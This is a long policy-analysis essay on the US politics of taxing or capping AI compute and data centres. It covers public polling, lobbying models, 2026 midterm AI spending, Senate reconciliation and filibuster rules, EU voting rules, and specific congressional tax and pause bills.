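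People mostly give local reasons for their views on data centres. In a June survey of more than 3,200 adults, opponents most often wrote about water, resources and the environment, according to the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, found that the effect people expected a data centre to have on quality of life mattered more than any other single factor, including power bills.

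The Virginia researchers also asked people who didn't support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. Paying that to everyone in a county of 24,000 people would cost $240 million, less than 4% of the price of the Clarksville project. For 22% of those asked, $1 million would not be enough, and perhaps no amount would be. Most opponents seem willing to accept money for a local nuisance, though the answers were hypothetical and people had good reason to ask for a lot. A minority seem closer to the voters who think it wrong to sell permission to do harm.

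### Support for a pause or a ban

Most Americans want some restraint on AI itself. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026). In a May survey of 1,002 registered voters, 80% said that regulating AI should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and 19% said the reverse (Fox News, 2026). Someone who holds either majority view could be open to a tax, a licence or a ban.

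Support for pausing AI development depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. In September, the progressive polling organisation Data for Progress found that 68% of voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The same month, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for the news outlet Politico whether to pause AI development or continue it. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48% chose a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know.

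Part of the 20-point gap may come from the samples, since one covered voters and the other all adults. But naming the alternative probably matters too. Someone asked to support or oppose a bill can approve of its aim without thinking about what would happen otherwise, whereas Politico's question presented every respondent with the alternative of continued development. A campaign against a real pause would present that alternative more forcefully.

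### Support for taxes on AI companies

Pollsters have asked Americans about taxes on AI companies and what to do with the money, but no known poll from 2026 includes a question about a tax on compute or tokens by name. In one Data for Progress survey, 74% of voters supported a tax on AI companies if it paid for retraining displaced workers, and the same share did if it paid for a job-creation programme. Support was 70% if the money went to unemployment insurance and 59% if it funded a universal basic income.

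The 15-point spread resembles the pattern for carbon taxes, which are also more popular when the revenue helps to solve the problem than when everybody gets an equal payment. Cash does better in other polls. In Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, a direct payment funded by a tax on AI profits was the first choice of nearly every group except the youngest adults, who preferred public ownership, retraining and similar ideas. Just Capital, a non-profit that surveys attitudes to business, asked how to share AI's wealth, while Data for Progress asked about a tax to fund particular programmes. People may see the first as sharing a gain and the second as repairing damage.

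A tax on replacing workers is popular too. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that 69% of working-class voters in a poll supported taxing large companies that replace workers with AI and putting the money in a fund for the unemployed. This was the least popular idea in the survey. Free training for displaced workers got 84%, and rules forcing companies to share the gains from AI with their staff got 79%. The New Republic reports that Working Families Power, a progressive campaign group, commissioned the poll, and that respondents also backed temporary limits or moratoriums on new data centres. Many of the same people evidently support both taxes and limits when asked about them separately.

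Some voters would go beyond taxes. The polling company Verasight found that 69% of 1,690 adults supported making AI companies hand over half their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies* (2026). Like a windfall tax, this transfer wouldn't make another training run more expensive. It would also give citizens a reason to oppose a strict cap, as a dividend from a tax on frontier training would.

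Most of these proposals are not taxes that rise with compute use. The polled proposal closest to a corrective charge would require data-centre companies to pay for the grid upgrades they need. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, found that 78% of 2,202 registered voters supported this requirement in July, including 61% who supported it strongly. It would make companies pay for a cost they impose on others, as Pigou recommended, and people can easily see what the money is for.

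Public support for taxing a few rich companies has not yet been tested by an expensive campaign. The nearest test on 3 November was a California proposal to take 5% of billionaires' assets above $1 billion and spend the money on health care. A co-founder of Google spent more than $100 million opposing it, and the result was still too close to call later that week, according to Javaid in *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot measures*. On the same day, Floridians voted to cut property taxes, although this will cost their local governments billions. Voters who support a tax on others in a poll may support it less once opponents tell them they will end up paying.

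### When people have to choose

The most useful polls for comparing policies make respondents choose between two at a time, as in the voting model. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours stronger regulation, did this with 1,007 likely voters in June for *AI Toplines* (2026). In its poll, "guardrails" are safety and security requirements for advanced models, and the ban would temporarily make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones.

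| Choice between | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and no regulation of AI | 78% | 8% |
| A ban on more powerful AI and no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Guardrails and a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails and without them | 73% | 6% |
| No new local data centres and local data centres without AI guardrails | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails and no new local data centres | 47% | 38% |

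In each set of three, guardrails beat both of the other options, which makes them the Condorcet winner. But a ban also beats doing nothing by a wide margin. When a ballot offers only those two options, as most of the November ballots did, the ban wins even when most people would prefer guardrails. One of the Ottawa organisers also said that a town with a data centre needs "guardrails" and "guidelines".

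ARI found a larger preference for rules. Given a choice between "clear rules" and a moratorium on all new data centres, 57% chose the rules and 23% the moratorium. If a data centre disclosed its electricity use, paid for its infrastructure and went through a public review, 58% would let it go ahead and 24% would still stop it. ARI's rules may have been more popular than AIPI's guardrails on AI systems because they deal with bills and local consultation, which the guardrails mostly don't. The wording also helped, since few people object to clear rules. ARI also advertises that 71% of voters want stronger rules or limits on construction, but that includes 42% who see benefits in data centres and want stronger rules, and 29% who want communities to limit building.

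None of these choices includes a tax. The nearest comparison between paying and limiting comes from *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), a December 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters by the progressive polling project Navigator. It tested two replies to the argument that America should build more data centres. A reply about protecting consumers and the environment and making technology companies "pay their fair share" had a net rating of +44, while one about slowing or stopping construction had +4. This suggests that many people would let the industry grow if companies paid their share. But the replies also differed in other ways, since the first promised environmental protection and the second attacked "tech billionaires". The result may not have lasted either, because at the time more voters still supported a local data centre (36%) than opposed one (32%).

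In a direct choice, the prospect of revenue can also draw about as much support as a ban. Napolitan News Service asked voters to choose between a candidate who would ban new data centres because of their energy and water use and one who would build them for the jobs and tax revenue. The first candidate got 41% and the second 42%. Any tax would have to be large and visible enough for voters to believe the second candidate's promise.

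Only one survey put a tax on AI and a ban in the same list. In June, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) asked 1,000 adults to tick every policy they would ask for. About 40% ticked a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay a dividend to all Americans, 36% ticked an end to tax breaks for data centres and 18% ticked a ban on AI. Only 9% ticked "do nothing". More than twice as many people ticked the tax as the ban, but the ban was on all use of AI, including the chatbots people already like. Verasight didn't offer a cap on frontier training, which would leave existing chatbots alone.

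## How lobbying, committees and voting rules shape a legislature's choice

Legislators, not voters, write most laws. They also listen to companies and campaigners, depend on committee chairs to let a bill through, and sometimes need far more than half the votes to pass one. A legislature can therefore pass a policy the median voter likes less than the alternative, or pass nothing, even when most voters want some restraint on AI compute.

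### The market for political support

*The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) compares a legislature to a market in which interest groups offer legislators campaign contributions and other help in return for supporting a particular policy instrument. Legislators can support an instrument by voting for it, persuading colleagues or steering a bill through committee. Each legislator gives more support until the harm to them of giving any more would outweigh what the groups offer. A group may also offer help to an opponent of its policy in return for less active opposition. The legislature generally chooses the instrument with the most total support.

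The model was meant to explain why Congress had nearly always chosen limits on pollution over taxes, and why it gave tradable permits away when it used them. Keohane and colleagues argue that most participants had their own reasons to prefer limits.

Firms opposed pollution taxes almost unanimously, because limits and free permits cost them less. Many environmental groups saw a tax as a licence to pollute and expected the rate to be hard to raise later. They also feared that a tax would move the issue from the environment committees, where they had allies, to the more conservative tax committees. The Environmental Defense Fund was an exception and backed tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in 1990, arguing that cheaper cuts would make deeper ones politically possible.

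Legislators liked limits because the costs were hidden in the price of goods. A strict limit also made a good slogan, and Congress could soften it with exemptions that few voters would notice. Free permits let legislators reward particular firms and districts.

Consumers would gain from cheaper regulation but seldom organise to demand it. Keohane and colleagues illustrate this with American peanut policy, which transferred $255 million a year from consumers to growers between 1982 and 1987. The policy cost each consumer $1.23 a year and earned each grower $11,100, so only the growers had much reason to lobby. A free compute quota could benefit a few frontier firms in the same way, although many of their customers are large businesses that could afford to lobby against it.

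Firms in an industry don't always agree. In 1986, when Congress considered how to allocate takeoff and landing slots at the busiest airports, the large airlines that already held most of the slots wanted to keep them for free. Smaller airlines that were trying to grow wanted an auction or a lottery. AI companies would probably split the same way over licences based on past use.

The evidence for the model is thin, as Keohane and colleagues acknowledge. One study found that limits on cotton dust raised the share prices of cotton producers, while a more comprehensive one found the opposite. The preference for limits is also not universal. European governments at the time used pollution taxes far more often than tradable permits, though usually at rates too low to reduce pollution.

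### How lobbying distorts a tax and a quota

Lobbying continues after the government has chosen an instrument, because firms can still try to loosen it. Finkelshtain and Kislev (1997), in *Prices versus Quantities*, compare how well a tax and a quota withstand this lobbying. In their model, the government values both social welfare and political contributions, and would set the harmful activity at the best level for society if nobody lobbied. Firms pay the government to allow more of the activity, and it does so until one more unit would, in its view, do more damage than the contributions are worth. The more a lobby gains from each extra unit, the further the policy moves from the best level.

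Suppose an industry uses 100 units of compute. Each unit costs $60 to rent, and the last one is worth $100 to the firm that uses it. The government can hold use at 100 with a tax of $40 per unit or with 100 free licences. Suppose also that a 1% fall in the full price, including tax, raises use by 2%.

Now suppose the firms lobby for two more units of compute. Under the quota, they need two more licences worth $40 each, so they gain $80. Under the tax, they need a cut of $1 per unit, which saves them about $100 on the units they already use. Because the tax cut is worth more, they lobby harder for it, and the government allows more compute under the tax than under the quota.

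The result reverses if only half the industry lobbies. These firms get just $50 of the tax cut, because the other half goes to competitors that contributed nothing. Two extra licences are still worth $80 to whoever receives them. In general, lobbying distorts the tax less than the quota if:

σ / (*s* × |η|) < 1

Here σ is the lobbying firms' share of the industry's use, *s* is the tax as a share of the full price (0.4 in the example), and η is the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use when the price changes by 1%. The ratio on the left is the lobby's gain from the tax cut divided by its gain from the licences.

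| Share of industry that lobbies | Elasticity (ignoring the minus sign) | Gain from tax cut | Gain from two licences | Distorted less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | $200 | $80 | Quota |
| All | 2 | $100 | $80 | Quota |
| Half | 2 | $50 | $80 | Tax |
| All | 4 | $50 | $80 | Tax |

Firms also spend less on lobbying over the instrument that lobbying distorts less. But according to the 1995 working-paper version, *s* and η themselves depend on the outcome of the lobbying. If firms got the tax down to $10, an extra licence under an equally loose quota would be worth only $10, while a further tax cut would still save money on every unit. With the whole industry lobbying and an elasticity of 2, the ratio would rise from 1.25 to 3.5, so small taxes are easier to lobby away than large ones.

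For AI, much depends on how many firms the tax covers. A tax that covered all the world's AI compute and made up 40% of the full price would withstand lobbying better than a quota at any elasticity above 0.95, if only the five top developers, which hold 38% of that compute, lobbied against it. If the tax covered only those five firms and they lobbied together, the elasticity would have to be above 2.5. But a broad tax would also provoke lobbying by chip owners such as Microsoft and Amazon, which would raise σ again.

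Lobbying can also give the government useful information about firms' costs, though Miyaoka (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities with Strategic Communication between Government and Polluting Industry*, finds that an industry's messages can be informative under a quota but never under a tax. A quota can bring firms windfall profits, so they don't always want the loosest quota. This finding is a point in favour of quotas for a regulator that knows as little about frontier firms' costs as Weitzman's planner does.

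### What AI companies spent in 2026

Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, campaigned over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First spent more than $63 million.

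Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These win rates are a poor measure of influence, because a committee can raise its rate by supporting candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that in the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, AI and cryptocurrency committees together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so the figures are weak evidence about AI money alone.

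Leading the Future's best-known success was defeating Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But the campaign angered many OpenAI employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, where she lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points.

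Even a winning candidate may not vote as a donor hopes. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

Companies also spend much smaller sums lobbying officials directly. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that between July and September Nvidia declared $2.15 million of federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, more than any other large technology company. These amounts are tiny compared with what a tax on AI revenue could cost them.

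### Licensing, taxes or neither

None of these companies or committees is known to have lobbied for a fixed quota on compute or a tax on it. Anthropic has come closest to asking for a licence. In June 2026 it proposed mandatory independent testing and government power to block or delay dangerous models, which would resemble a safety licence. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research.

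According to Semafor, OpenAI wants a federal law that builds on existing state laws, and has lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors can share information. OpenAI's April policy proposals also included tax reform, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026). Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, wants federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. It has also campaigned for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, citing Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

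Frontier firms have not asked for a tax, as Keohane and colleagues would predict. It is more surprising that they have not asked for a free quota, which could make them richer. One explanation is that they expect to earn more from growth than from scarcity. Another is that a company asking Congress to restrict its whole industry would invite the accusation that it wanted a cartel.

Opponents of regulation also have an easier task than supporters because they need to stop a bill at only one stage. A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". That is normally true of a licensing law, but a tax can pass with fewer.

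### Sixty votes for a licence, 51 for a tax

Senators can keep a bill from coming to a vote by prolonging debate, a tactic called the filibuster, unless 60 of the 100 vote to end the debate. A bill requiring licences for frontier training would normally need those 60 votes.

A tax can avoid a Senate filibuster through budget reconciliation, a procedure for carrying out Congress's annual budget plan. The House and Senate first agree on a plan that instructs particular committees to change revenue or spending. The Senate then limits debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it.

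The Byrd rule keeps unrelated provisions out of budget reconciliation bills. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change revenue or spending, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

An ordinary compute tax should pass this test, but a very high one might not. In the earlier example of a firm that buys compute in blocks, a tax of $60 million per block, twice the original rate, would have stopped the firm from using any compute and raised nothing. Opponents could object that such a tax was really a ban. Reconciliation therefore suits a tax that leaves much of the activity in place, which people who fear a catastrophe do not want.

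A free licence would almost certainly not qualify for budget reconciliation, because any fees would be incidental to the restrictions. An auctioned quota would have a better chance. Congress used a reconciliation act in 1993 to let the government auction radio licences, although radio licensing already existed. A compute quota would have a stronger case the more it resembled a sale of scarce rights rather than a new set of safety rules.

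Each route has failed in energy policy. In 1993 the House passed President Clinton's broad tax on energy as part of a reconciliation bill. Democrats had a majority of only two on the Senate's tax committee, so one Democrat's opposition was enough to block the tax. The committee replaced it with a small increase in fuel taxes, and the bill passed by 51 votes to 50. In 2009 the House passed a cap on greenhouse-gas emissions by 219 votes to 212. The Senate had already voted against using reconciliation for such a cap, so the cap needed more votes than the tax had, and Senate leaders never found the 60 required.

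In 2025, AI companies tried to use the budget process to block state AI laws through a measure in President Trump's tax bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. To satisfy the Byrd rule, senators rewrote the measure as a condition on federal broadband money. The budget process protected the measure from a filibuster, but it still needed a majority, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

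A law passed by a simple majority is also easier to undo. In 2022 Democrats used reconciliation to create a charge on methane emissions from oil and gas producers. In 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to postpone it until 2034. A licensing law would be harder to pass but also harder to repeal, because either would normally take 60 votes in the Senate.

The president can veto either kind of law, even one passed through reconciliation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. In January 2016 President Obama vetoed a reconciliation bill that would have repealed much of the Affordable Care Act. When Congress and the president belong to different parties, reconciliation mainly lets the majority force the president to decide on a bill.

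### One tax committee or many others

The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, though the Senate can amend them. Tax bills go to the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee. Licensing bills go mainly to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, but a broad AI law also affects research, education, the courts and national security.

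A committee can refuse to send a bill to the full chamber. Keohane and colleagues note that the chair controls the committee's agenda, and that an existing policy can survive long after most legislators have turned against it. Each extra committee that handles a bill gives opponents another chance to stop it and lobbyists another chance to change it.

The committee system can lead sponsors to split up a broad proposal, as happened with the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page draft in June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject.

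The bills assigned to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules for frontier developers, went to Energy and Commerce and had not yet had a hearing. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. Splitting the package let the easier parts advance, but it separated the safety rules from the research and training money that might have attracted votes for them. Obernolte hoped to recombine the parts for a vote in December.

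By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That could satisfy more Democrats in the House but would make Republican votes in the Senate harder to find.

A special committee on AI could bring these subjects together. The next speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, had not ruled one out in October, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own powers. Such a committee might also improve a tax's chances. According to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), many restrictions on tax credits for Chinese-linked companies originated in the House's select committee on China.

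### Where the rules favour limits

The European Union's voting rules make taxes harder to pass than limits. Any member country can veto a common tax. Most regulation needs only the European Parliament's approval and a qualified majority of member countries, meaning at least 15 of the 27 with at least 65% of the population.

In 1992 the European Commission proposed a tax on energy and carbon that would have started at $3 per barrel of oil or its equivalent and risen to $10. Britain objected to giving the EU a say over taxation, several poorer countries worried about the cost, and industry lobbied hard against the tax. The governments never reached the unanimous agreement they needed. In 2003 the EU adopted emissions trading under the rules for environmental regulation, so no single country could veto it.

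Factors besides the voting rule probably contributed to the different outcomes. By 2003 the EU had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions. Governments also had to give away at least 95% of the allowances in the first three years, which made trading much more acceptable to industry than a tax. The EU did agree on minimum energy taxes the same month, but it kept the rates low and allowed many exemptions to get every country's approval.

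A closer comparison for AI is the 3% tax on large technology companies' digital revenue that the European Commission proposed in 2018. It needed every government's consent, but Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and others opposed it, and the plan collapsed the following year. The AI Act needed only a qualified majority. A European limit on training compute could pass the same way, while a common token tax would probably need unanimity. Individual countries could still tax tokens themselves, as France and others did with digital revenue.

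Some American states also make taxes harder to pass than other laws. California, Arizona, Nevada and Florida require two-thirds of both houses for most tax increases, and Oregon requires three-fifths. As in the voting model, a supermajority rule protects the existing policy, but of the two instruments, these states apply it only to the tax.

California authorised its cap on greenhouse gases in 2006 without a two-thirds majority. Businesses later sued, arguing that the state's auction of allowances was an illegal tax. A state appeals court rejected the argument in 2017, but legislators still secured a two-thirds vote to extend the programme that year, partly to avoid another lawsuit. Like Congress's treatment of radio auctions, the case suggests that selling licences can raise money without legally being a tax. An auctioned compute quota might be a practical compromise where taxes need a supermajority.

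### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress. By 1 December they had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and held 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Chuck Schumer will continue to lead the Senate Democrats.

| Route | Votes needed | If every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing law | 60 in the Senate, a majority in the House | Needs 4 Republican senators |
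| Tax through reconciliation | A majority in each house | Needs no Republicans and has 5 Senate votes to spare |
| Either one over a veto | 67 in the Senate, 290 in the House | Needs 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives |

The tax committees no longer look like the conservative obstacle that environmental groups feared. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, has drafted a tax on data-centre revenue. Akin notes that Schumer helped release the draft. Richard Neal of Massachusetts is the senior Democrat on Ways and Means, which is expected to have at least a dozen vacancies. In the outgoing Congress, Maria Cantwell led the Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee and Frank Pallone led those on House Energy and Commerce. The party usually makes these leaders chairs when it wins a majority, though House Democrats are discussing term limits for committee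 leaders.

A tax therefore has the easier path through Congress, because it needs fewer votes and fewer committees, and one of its supporters will run the Senate committee that matters most. Congress also needs money, including more than $100 billion in extra revenue to renew the highway programme. Mayer Brown thinks a separate data-centre tax is unlikely to become law, but sees a chance of adding one to a bill that has to pass. A president who might veto a tax on its own would find it harder to veto a bill that also paid for roads.

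Such a bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, but some Republicans already support ending tax breaks for data centres. Democrats also disagree among themselves, and the party could quickly lose its five spare votes if senators from states with many data centres objected. Any tax that passed would probably fall on data centres in general and might do little to slow frontier training.

Legislators can also attach limits to essential bills. In November members of both parties tried to add restrictions on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill, with support from both parties' House leaders. A defence bill suits limits that legislators can present as a matter of national security, whereas a highway bill suits measures that raise money.

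The president can also impose some limits without a new law, but cannot create a general compute tax without Congress. In June 2026, without a vote in Congress, the Trump administration used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. The Center for American Progress called this "de facto licensing". An executive order earlier that month had said the government was not creating a licensing system, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). The administration lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The restrictions applied to finished models and did not cap compute.

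## What legislatures have proposed and enacted

Congress has not passed a tax or a limit on AI compute, but its members drafted many of both in 2026, and some members drafted one of each. On 6 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to tax AI tokens and fund public jobs with the revenue. Seven weeks later, he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause frontier AI development. They meant the tax to address job losses and the pause to prevent loss of human control, so they did not have to choose between the two. State and local governments have gone further than Congress, mostly because of concerns about electricity, noise and land.

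### Taxes on data-centre revenue

The most detailed tax plan in Congress comes from Senator Ron Wyden. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, an August 2026 white paper by his Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff, proposes an excise at a "low single-digit rate" on the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States. The draft bill that followed does not specify the rate, according to Mayer Brown, but requires a higher one for data centres used by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies.

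Wyden's staff would tax companies that use their own data centres, and so sell no compute, on an estimate of what each site should have earned. The estimate would include part of the cost of the site's buildings and equipment, plus its rent, wages and electricity, plus a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on this sum or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater. An operator whose only customer was its own AI division would owe $36 million if these costs came to $1 billion a year, the margin was 20% and the tax was 3%.

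This rule might cover every site of an operator with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and any site where one customer uses more than half the services and spends at least $2 billion a year on data centres, including the sites that serve OpenAI. Small local operators and companies' own small computer departments would be exempt. Everyone except the largest companies would also pay less in proportion to their pre-2024 assets. The staff asked for suggestions on how to spend the money, and Wyden wants to give priority to people who lose out from AI.

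Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposes a 10% tax on the same base, according to Mayer Brown. Neither tax would do much to slow frontier training. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the gains would offset a 3% rise in the price of compute in six days and a 10% rise in less than three weeks. Wyden's staff write that their proposals "will not end data center development" and present the tax as a way to raise money.

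The main objection to a tax on receipts is that it does not depend on profit. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, argues that even a low rate could push some data centres' total tax above their profit. If an operator earns $100 and spends $95, a 3% tax takes $3 of its $5 profit before it pays any other tax. If it spends only $70, the same tax takes $3 of its $30 profit. Michel's warning therefore applies mainly to operators with thin margins that cannot raise their prices, and much less to companies earning high rents from scarce chips.

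Michel works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which also objects to the draft's treatment of real estate investment trusts. These are property companies that can deduct dividends from their taxable income. The institute explains that the draft would in effect bar trusts with less than 80% of their shares on a public exchange from buying data centres of 25 megawatts or more. Publicly traded trusts could still buy the same buildings and keep the deduction. This is a good objection to the provision as a corrective measure, because a data centre uses the same amount of water and power whoever owns the shares.

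Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supports Wyden's tax but also wants a tax on data centres' energy use. The energy tax could fall each year for operators that cut household electricity rates by at least 1%. Operators don't set those rates, so they would presumably have to take on more of the utility's costs. Public Citizen would count any site of 20 megawatts or more as a data centre. It also wants Congress or the federal energy regulator to set a "maximum threshold limit" for data centres, which sounds like a cap, but it doesn't specify what would be limited.

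### Taxes on electricity and tokens

Several bills would tax electricity, which is easier to measure than compute. Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, wrote the simplest, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*. Any data centre with a capacity above 1 megawatt would pay 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. The Treasury would divide the money equally among five federal funds, for conservation, housing, toxic waste, highways and energy technology.

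Under Salinas's tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data centre running all year would owe $8.8 million, about a fifth of what it would owe at the 5.2-cent rate that Bornstein and Bedi discuss. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. That implies taxable use of 176 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what American data centres used in 2023, so the tax would probably raise more now.

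The Clean Cloud Act of 2025, from Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman, would instead charge data centres and cryptocurrency miners for the carbon emissions from the power they use. Whitehouse called the bill "a marker for where this industry needs to be" (Axios, *Whitehouse sets a marker on data center power spike*, 2025). A carbon charge avoids Bornstein and Bedi's complaint that electricity taxes treat clean power and coal alike. It would also let a developer using clean power train a model of any size without paying the charge.

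Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tax on energy use under which "the bigger the data center, the more they pay", but she has not named a rate, according to Jacobs in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Even a flat tax per kilowatt-hour would charge larger data centers more, because they use more energy. If Warren also wants larger sites to pay a higher rate, companies would have a reason to build several smaller ones instead.

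California's Senate has considered a narrower tax increase, on the natural gas that data centres burn to make their own electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Data Center Bill Shows Skepticism of Development Costs* (2026). Operators could avoid it by buying power from the grid, which would reduce local air pollution but could strain the grid further.

Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act is the only one of these bills that taxes AI use directly. Leddy reports that it would tax tokens at a rate linked to the national unemployment rate. The money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration and for jobs in areas such as childcare, housing construction and research. Because the rate would rise with unemployment, Congress would not need to predict how much harm AI will do to workers. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, and AI companies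 would pay more for job losses they had not caused. The rate also would not rise if AI lowered wages without putting people out of work.

### Ending tax breaks, and a levy paid in shares

Other bills would raise the cost of data centres by removing tax breaks. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* in July. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment from its taxable income in the first year, and the bill would end it for AI data centres. A site would count as an AI data centre if it had at least one graphics chip and at least 20% of it served AI.

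Without bonus depreciation, companies could still deduct the full cost of servers, but only over several years. On $1 billion of servers, the deduction saves $210 million in federal tax either way. Spreading the deduction over the normal schedule for computers makes that saving worth about $26 million less at an interest rate of 8%. For a profitable company, Warner's bill would therefore work like a one-off tax of about 2.6% on new servers, without making existing ones more expensive to run.

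Buildings with one of the two highest ratings under LEED, a green-building standard, would keep the tax break. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours equal tax treatment of investments, thinks this could encourage energy efficiency. A developer could also train an extremely capable model in such a building without losing the tax break. The bill would separately require all data centres of 25 megawatts or more to report their water and electricity use, with fines of up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report. Those reports would give officials much of the information they need to collect an electricity tax.

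Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wants to end state and local tax breaks for data centers through a federal tax equal to 100% of any such incentive (Staver, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*). States could still offer incentives, but they would have little reason to, because the money would go to the federal treasury. If the tax stopped all such incentives, it would raise no revenue. The effect on a particular project could be small. S&P Global (2026) reports that Moreno asked one Ohio company to give up incentives worth about $4.5 million on a $136 million expansion, or 3% of the cost.

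Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take much more money from AI companies without charging for compute. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, a hostile account from a libertarian magazine, describes a one-time tax of 50%, paid in newly issued shares, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year. The definition also covers makers of chips, servers and robots. A public fund would hold the shares and pay out 5% of their average value each year. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion, so it would pay out $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 per American annually rather than monthly as the headline states.

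The levy would also give the government half the votes in each company. Its representatives on company boards would have to vote for public safety and workers' welfare, even against the company's financial interests, so they could press for slower training. Reason objects that companies run this way might not stay profitable, and the fund would then shrink. A shrinking fund would be a serious flaw if the levy was meant to pay dividends, but a lesser one if it was meant to give the government control.

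### The bargain in Virginia

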